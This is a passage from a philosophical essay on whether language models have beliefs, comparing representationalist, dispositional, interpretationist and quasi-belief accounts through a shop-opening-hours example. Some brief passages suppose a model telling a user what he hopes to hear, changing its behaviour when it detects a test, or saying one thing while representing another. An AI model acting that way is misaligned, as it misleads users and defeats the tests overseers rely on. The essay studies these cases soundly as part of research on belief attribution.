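The argument about chatting is the weakest part of the case. It depends on the assumption that a model cannot hold a belief in its activations or its context. Those who locate the believer in a single conversation would deny this. A person with severe amnesia can change her mind for a good reason during a conversation, even if she remembers none of it an hour later. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that some of what models do in a chat doesn't look much like association. For example, a model told that x = 1, 2 and 3 go with y = 3, 5 and 7 can answer that x = 4 goes with y = 9, as if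 it had found the rule y = 2x + 1.

The boundary between association and inference is also in dispute. Cameron Buckner describes lions that normally avoid giraffes but have learned to attack those stuck in a sandy riverbed. He counts a lion's judgement that a giraffe is stuck in this way as a simple inference, although it develops from associations. On his view, a model trained entirely by association could still make inferences.

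If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, fine-tuning for truthfulness wouldn't make a model's thinking rational, because it is only more conditioning. But their conclusion is about transitions, while a norm of consistency is about the beliefs a thinker has at one time. Suppose Ann came to believe by association that the shop was shut, while still believing it was open. Nobody could criticise the association as a bad inference, but on Broome's and Worsnip's view she would be irrational while she held both beliefs. The same would be true of a model that thinks only by association, if the states it ends up in are beliefs.

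## What would justify saying that a model believes something

A norm of consistency applies to a model only if it has beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what would show that it does, and one case illustrates most of the disagreement.

A model tells Ann that a shop is shut all day on Sundays, and it gives the same answer however she words the question. Each time she asks it to order a cake from the shop for the weekend, it picks Saturday, although the ordering tool also accepts Sunday. In another conversation, Bo asks the same model whether the shop is open on Sunday mornings, and it answers yes. Neither Ann nor Bo has told the model anything about the shop.

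If the shop is shut all day on Sundays, it is shut on Sunday mornings, so the model's denial obviously contradicts its statement to Ann. Does the model believe that the shop is shut on Sundays?

### Representationalism

A representationalist would say the model believes this only if it has an internal state that represents the shop as shut on Sundays and functions as a belief. The answers and the choice of Saturday are evidence of what that state does.

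Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding a proposition represented inside a system is not enough to show that the system believes it. A system might represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain group because it believes this, or because it has this as a goal. It might also be only supposing it. If Ann asked a model what to do if the shop were shut on Sundays, the model could represent the shop as shut on Sundays and recommend Saturday without believing that it is.

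Chalmers distinguishes beliefs that a person has even while asleep, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from judgements she is actively making. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode beliefs and its activations would encode judgements. A model could therefore have a belief, encoded in its weights, that plays no part in a particular conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe research that bears on whether one state could underlie many answers. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, produced its outputs. The same internal features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts of the model handled only the last step. The model also combined separately stored facts to reach an answer. If researchers found that one such feature underlay all the model's answers to Ann, they would have evidence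 of a single state rather than a separate learned response to each wording.

The verdict on the case depends on what happened inside the model:

- If one state produced both the answers to Ann and the choice of Saturday but was inactive when Bo asked, the model has the belief and failed to use it, as Lucille failed to come up with Gretl's name.
- If that state was also active when Bo asked, something else overrode it, such as a tendency to say yes. The model may then have misreported what it believes.
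- If unrelated mechanisms produced the answers and the choice, no single state does the work of a belief.

A representationalist can accept some conflict between a believer's states. But Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether an internal representation can count as a belief if it doesn't stably guide behaviour across prompts. A state that affected only the model's replies to one person's questions would be a poor candidate for a belief.

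### Dispositionalism, and belief without consciousness

A dispositionalist can judge whether a model believes something without looking inside it. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Ordering for Saturday is a good way to get a cake if the shop is shut on Sundays, so the model's choice fits the belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Stalnaker in *AI Wellbeing* and conclude that almost all the theories they consider suggest that *language agents*, programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs.

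In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that believing something is nothing more than having certain dispositions to act, feel and think. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted when she sees a pair, and to think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. In his view, brain structure matters only because it supports these dispositions. He compares belief to extraversion, since a creature with a completely different brain would still be an extravert if it acted and felt like one.

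Feeling revolted is a conscious experience, and on Schwitzgebel's view a system with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer. He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, with no accepted way to settle it. He therefore defines belief*, pronounced with or without the asterisk, which requires only the right behaviour and the dispositions that we can define in terms of behaviour. A language model has a belief* if:

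- it consistently affirms the proposition when someone asks about it directly;
- it frequently does so when the proposition is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the proposition, claims not to know it, or denies something that straightforwardly follows from it and the model's other beliefs*;
- it commonly draws conclusions from the proposition and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it will write next;
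- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence counts against the proposition.

Schwitzgebel thought the models of early 2025 did not generally meet these conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models did much better with common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Those models are long out of date, but the conditions apply equally to newer ones.

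The model's answers to Ann meet the condition about direct questions, but its answer to Bo counts against the condition about denials. That condition allows rare denials, so a researcher needs to know how often the model gives Bo's answer. If it does so in one conversation out of a thousand, it still has the belief*. If it says yes whenever someone asks about Sunday mornings, its dispositions are mixed. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls such cases "in-between", meaning that it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that she lacks it.

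Schwitzgebel adds that a description in terms of belief* need only be good enough for its purpose. Ann, who wants someone to order her cake, can reasonably say that the model believes* the shop is shut on Sundays. The same description would mislead Bo, who is deciding when to go out.

### Interpretationism

Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they judge a whole set of beliefs and desires by how well it explains what a system does. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that, roughly, a good enough explanation must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and accurately predict what the system would do in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. Saying that a woman buys coffee because she wants it is far simpler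 than explaining the purchase by the biology of her cells, which would not predict much more.

Lederman and Mahowald apply this test to a rival view, on which a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied page can refer to Shakespeare because the biographer who wrote the original did. They argue that new sentences from a model can get their meaning from human text in a similar way. New names are harder for this view to explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed when the Reign of Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably no human author had used it for him.

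One explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions. For example, the model should say yes if asked whether Marion Starlight had trained as a lawyer, because Robespierre had.

A defender of the photocopier comparison could say that the name refers to Robespierre because the user intended it to refer to whomever the model described. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the name would still seem to refer to him if a program that strings words together at random had produced the same prompt. They think their opponents' best reply is that readers give the name its meaning, but the opponents would then have to explain why the same marks would mean nothing if the wind had made them in sand.

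Lederman and Mahowald accept that this is evidence for belief only to the extent that interpretationism might be true. They also treat their examples as illustrations that need further testing. In the published abstract, they say only that interpretationists "may hold" that language models have such attitudes, and that very simple creatures may have them too.

Interpretationists such as Davidson, Lewis and Dennett held, in different ways, that coherence is part of what makes something a believer. How we judge Ann and Bo's model therefore depends on where we look for a coherent set of beliefs. If looking for coherent sets of beliefs, as Goldstein and Lederman do, leads us to treat each conversation as a separate agent, then the agent Ann talked to believes that the shop is shut on Sundays. The agent Bo talked to may believe something else without either agent contradicting itself.

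Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's changing answers may also come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If Bo's question showed that he hoped the shop was open, the model may have told him what he wanted to hear. Its answer would then be evidence of lying, and it could have believed throughout that the shop was shut. A researcher could test this by having someone ask the same question in a way that shows they hope the shop is shut. If the model then says it is shut, that supports the suggestion, although a model with no belief about the shop might also agree with everyone.

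### Representations and dispositions to act

Nearly every theory of belief combines internal representations with robust dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but they consider it an open question whether the models have these dispositions.

Some of the evidence about action comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. One version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous proposals if it had previously played the responder. This could be a strategy learned from experience, as it might be in a person, or it could be the sensitivity to earlier text that makes people doubt whether models have stable goals.

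Coding agents provide better evidence. They can break a large task into smaller ones, write and correct code in many files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this by saying that an agent wants the program to work and believes that a certain file contains the error. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution:

- users set the agents' goals;
- each session starts without any memory of earlier ones;
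- training, developers' instructions and users' requests may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a single set of goals.

These reasons count more against stable desires than against beliefs. An accountant whose employer sets all her tasks can still have beliefs about the accounts, and so can someone who will forget them tomorrow. But if, as interpretationists hold, beliefs and desires can only be attributed together, doubts about a system's desires are also doubts about its beliefs. For example, the model's choice of Saturday is evidence of a belief about Sundays only if the model was trying to get Ann her cake. If it picks Saturday whenever a tool offers it a choice of days, it would have picked Saturday whatever it believed about the shop's hours.

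### Quasi-belief and caution about the word

Chalmers has proposed the term *quasi-belief* for describing a model without settling whether it believes anything. As Congdon quotes him, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Interpretationists use this test for belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term. He notes that most philosophers don't think passing such a test is enough for belief.

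Quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. Quasi-beliefs still require some consistency, though Chalmers thinks a consistent core is enough. On his view, a system that is inconsistent on some subjects lacks quasi-beliefs about those subjects but can still have many others.

Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to the thread of a single conversation, so the entity Ann talked to quasi-believes that the shop is shut on Sundays, while the one Bo talked to may quasi-believe that it is open on Sunday mornings. Quasi-belief leaves open whether either entity really believes anything, whereas Schwitzgebel's belief* sets aside only the question of consciousness. Someone who thinks belief requires a certain kind of internal representation could accept that the model has the quasi-belief and still deny that it believes.

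Congdon objects that using the term "quasi-belief" postpones the interesting question. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to learn about the person typing, yet Congdon thinks it differs from a modern language model in more than degree. He is right that the term doesn't capture this difference. But Ann can use the term to predict when the model will order her cake without knowing what else separates the model from ELIZA.

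In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more worried about the ordinary words "knows", "believes" and "thinks". He warns that they encourage us to see these systems as more like people than they are, and that the temptation grows as the systems get better at imitating human language. He recommends repeatedly stepping back to remember how the systems work. Bo's conversation illustrates the danger. If a neighbour believes that the shop is shut all day on Sundays, we can rely on her not to send us there on Sunday morning. Anyone who says that the model "believes" this is likely to rely on it in the same way.

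Shanahan's caution was about how to speak of language models, and it did not rule out that later systems might deserve words like "believes". His *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) acknowledges that the weaknesses of early models are fading and that the sense of meeting another mind has become harder to resist. It calls language models "mind-like entities" and looks for a conception of consciousness that could fit them.

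### Starting from what models do

Goldstein and Levinstein follow the usual order of argument, taking theories of belief and checking whether models meet their conditions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reverse this order. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Cappelen and Dever argue directly that models have beliefs and desires because models can answer questions and make suggestions.

On this approach, the model's answer to Ann, including its suggestion of Saturday, is good evidence that it believes the shop is shut on Sundays, and its answer to Bo was a mistake. People make mistakes like this too, and we do not conclude that they have no beliefs.

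Coherence matters less here than it does for an interpretationist. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* reports that Cappelen and Dever characterize desire by eight typical features. For instance, a system that desires something tends to do what it believes will bring it about and to notice information that bears on it. The system needs enough of these features, but no single one is essential. If belief works similarly, failing to draw one obvious conclusion doesn't rule out belief.

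The difficulty is in the starting point, that ChatGPT answers questions. A recorded message can tell callers that a shop is shut on Sundays, yet the recording believes nothing. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT really answers questions and the recording doesn't, but they would then have to explain the difference. If they say that only a believer can answer a question, we would need to know whether the model believes anything before we could say that it had answered Ann. If they say that the model can respond to new questions and follow up on its answers, they are relying on much the same evidence as an interpretationist.

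### Why evidence from inside needs behaviour

As Chalmers points out, Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while Lewis's may use every physical fact about a person. Researchers can record all of a language model's activations, so they can come closer to the position of Lewis's interpreter with a model than with any human. Goldstein and Levinstein think this will eventually make the question of whether a model has beliefs easier for representationalists than for interpretationists.

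In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede doubt that such access is enough. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely *accepting* it. A treasurer may plan her budget as if a new roof will cost £20,000, although she thinks it will probably cost less. What she accepts guides her decisions and fits with her other plans, so a probe that looked for these features might mistake it for a belief. To tell the two apart, we have to see what she does in different circumstances. If a friend with nothing at stake asks what the roof will cost, she will give a lower figure. What someone accepts can change with the stakes even when the evidence, and therefore her belief, stays the same.

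Fragmentation causes a similar problem. When Ann asks her questions, a probe may detect a state in the model that represents the shop as shut. But only other conversations, such as Bo's, can show that this state does not guide everything the model says about Sundays.

Researchers also have to choose what to look for. In the Othello experiments, probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". Friedman and Duede compare this to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would never lead anyone to discover flight. Biologists had to watch birds before they could understand what feathers do.

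They recommend testing a model across many kinds of conversation, varying the training, the developer's instructions, the type of request, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that evidence about a model's internal mechanisms is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. Friedman and Duede still think such evidence can be useful once researchers know what behaviour they are trying to explain.

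### Belief and imitation

Behaviour can mislead too. Suppose Cleo agrees to spend a day answering every question as Ann would. Ann thinks the shop is shut on Sundays, but Cleo knows it is open. All day Cleo says it is shut, draws the conclusions that follow from this and orders her cakes for Saturday. Anyone who saw her only on that day would wrongly conclude that she believes the shop is shut on Sundays.

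The worry about language models is that they never stop playing a character. Congdon regards many of a model's apparent beliefs as predictions of what a character would say, and suggests speaking of models as "predicting" and "steering" instead of believing and desiring.

An interpretationist could reply that an imitation that never failed, in any possible situation, would be no different from belief, and that Cleo is merely imitating because she would act differently after the game. Schwitzgebel points out that, on such a purely behavioural view, an object made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted and reacted as a believer does, however impossible such an object may be. People who find that absurd will want evidence of something besides behaviour, such as conscious experience or internal representations.

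Researchers can test only some situations, and two different mechanisms may behave identically in all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned to add as we do on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Early in training, it had memorised the sums it had seen, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. Much later, it had learned a general method that amounts to moving around a circle. Testing only the training sums would not have distinguished these stages. Testing new sums showed the difference, and researchers identified the method by examining the network's internal calculations.

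New questions can therefore expose some imitations, but they are less useful if a model changes its behaviour when it detects a test. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests have to allow for this. If a model represented the shop as open but consistently told people it was shut, looking inside the model might be the only way to find out.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table orders five kinds of evidence by the number of these positions under which each would be a substantial reason to say that the model believes something. The column for dispositionalism concerns belief*. Shanahan's caution has no column because it is not a theory of belief.

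| Evidence | Cappelen and Dever | Dispositionalism | Interpretationism | Quasi-belief | Representationalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | Yes | Yes | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Inference to consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Guidance of action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Revision on evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| An internal state that causes all of these | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

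The three kinds in the middle have the same entries, so their order depends on which alternative explanations they help to rule out.

**Stable answers** are the easiest evidence to obtain. They satisfy one of Schwitzgebel's conditions, but if a recording would have given the same answers, an interpretationist can explain them without attributing beliefs to the model.

**Inference to consequences** rules out the recording. The best questions require the model to combine the belief with something else it takes to be true. For example, Bo might say that he leaves church at eleven on Sunday and ask where he can buy bread on the way home, without mentioning opening hours. If the model recommends the shop, it has failed to use what it told Ann.

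**Guidance of action** helps rule out a mere habit of speaking, especially when the belief is false. Schwitzgebel imagines a nurse's robot that has left some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. If the robot returns to the drawer, tells people that the pills are there and searches for them when it finds the drawer empty, its belief* about where the pills are can explain what it does, but their actual location cannot.

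**Revision on evidence** helps distinguish belief from acceptance and from a fixed rule. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that you believe something only if you ought to change your mind given strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do so only if you can. A sceptic who, like Gottlieb and colleagues, locates a model's beliefs in its fixed weights might add that a model cannot change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from their context. In one study, GPT-2 improved as the prompt gave it more examples, much as a reasoner using Bayes' rule would. On their account, a model could have active beliefs that change during a conversation even if the representations in its weights do not. To test the model Ann used, a researcher could show it a notice from the owner announcing Sunday opening. Its answers, inferences and choice of day should all change, and they should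 change less if the news comes from an unreliable website.

**An internal state that causes all of these** has the most support because it includes the other four kinds of evidence and adds what a representationalist wants. An internal state without the behaviour would persuade few people, since even a representationalist needs to know what the state does. Researchers could test for one by changing the suspected state and checking whether the model's answers, inferences, actions and responses to evidence change together. This would not show whether the model is conscious, so Schwitzgebel could still keep the asterisk.

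Slocum and colleagues came fairly close to this test when they compared behaviour with probe readings for implanted facts, but the readings did not explain which models would defend a fact under pressure.
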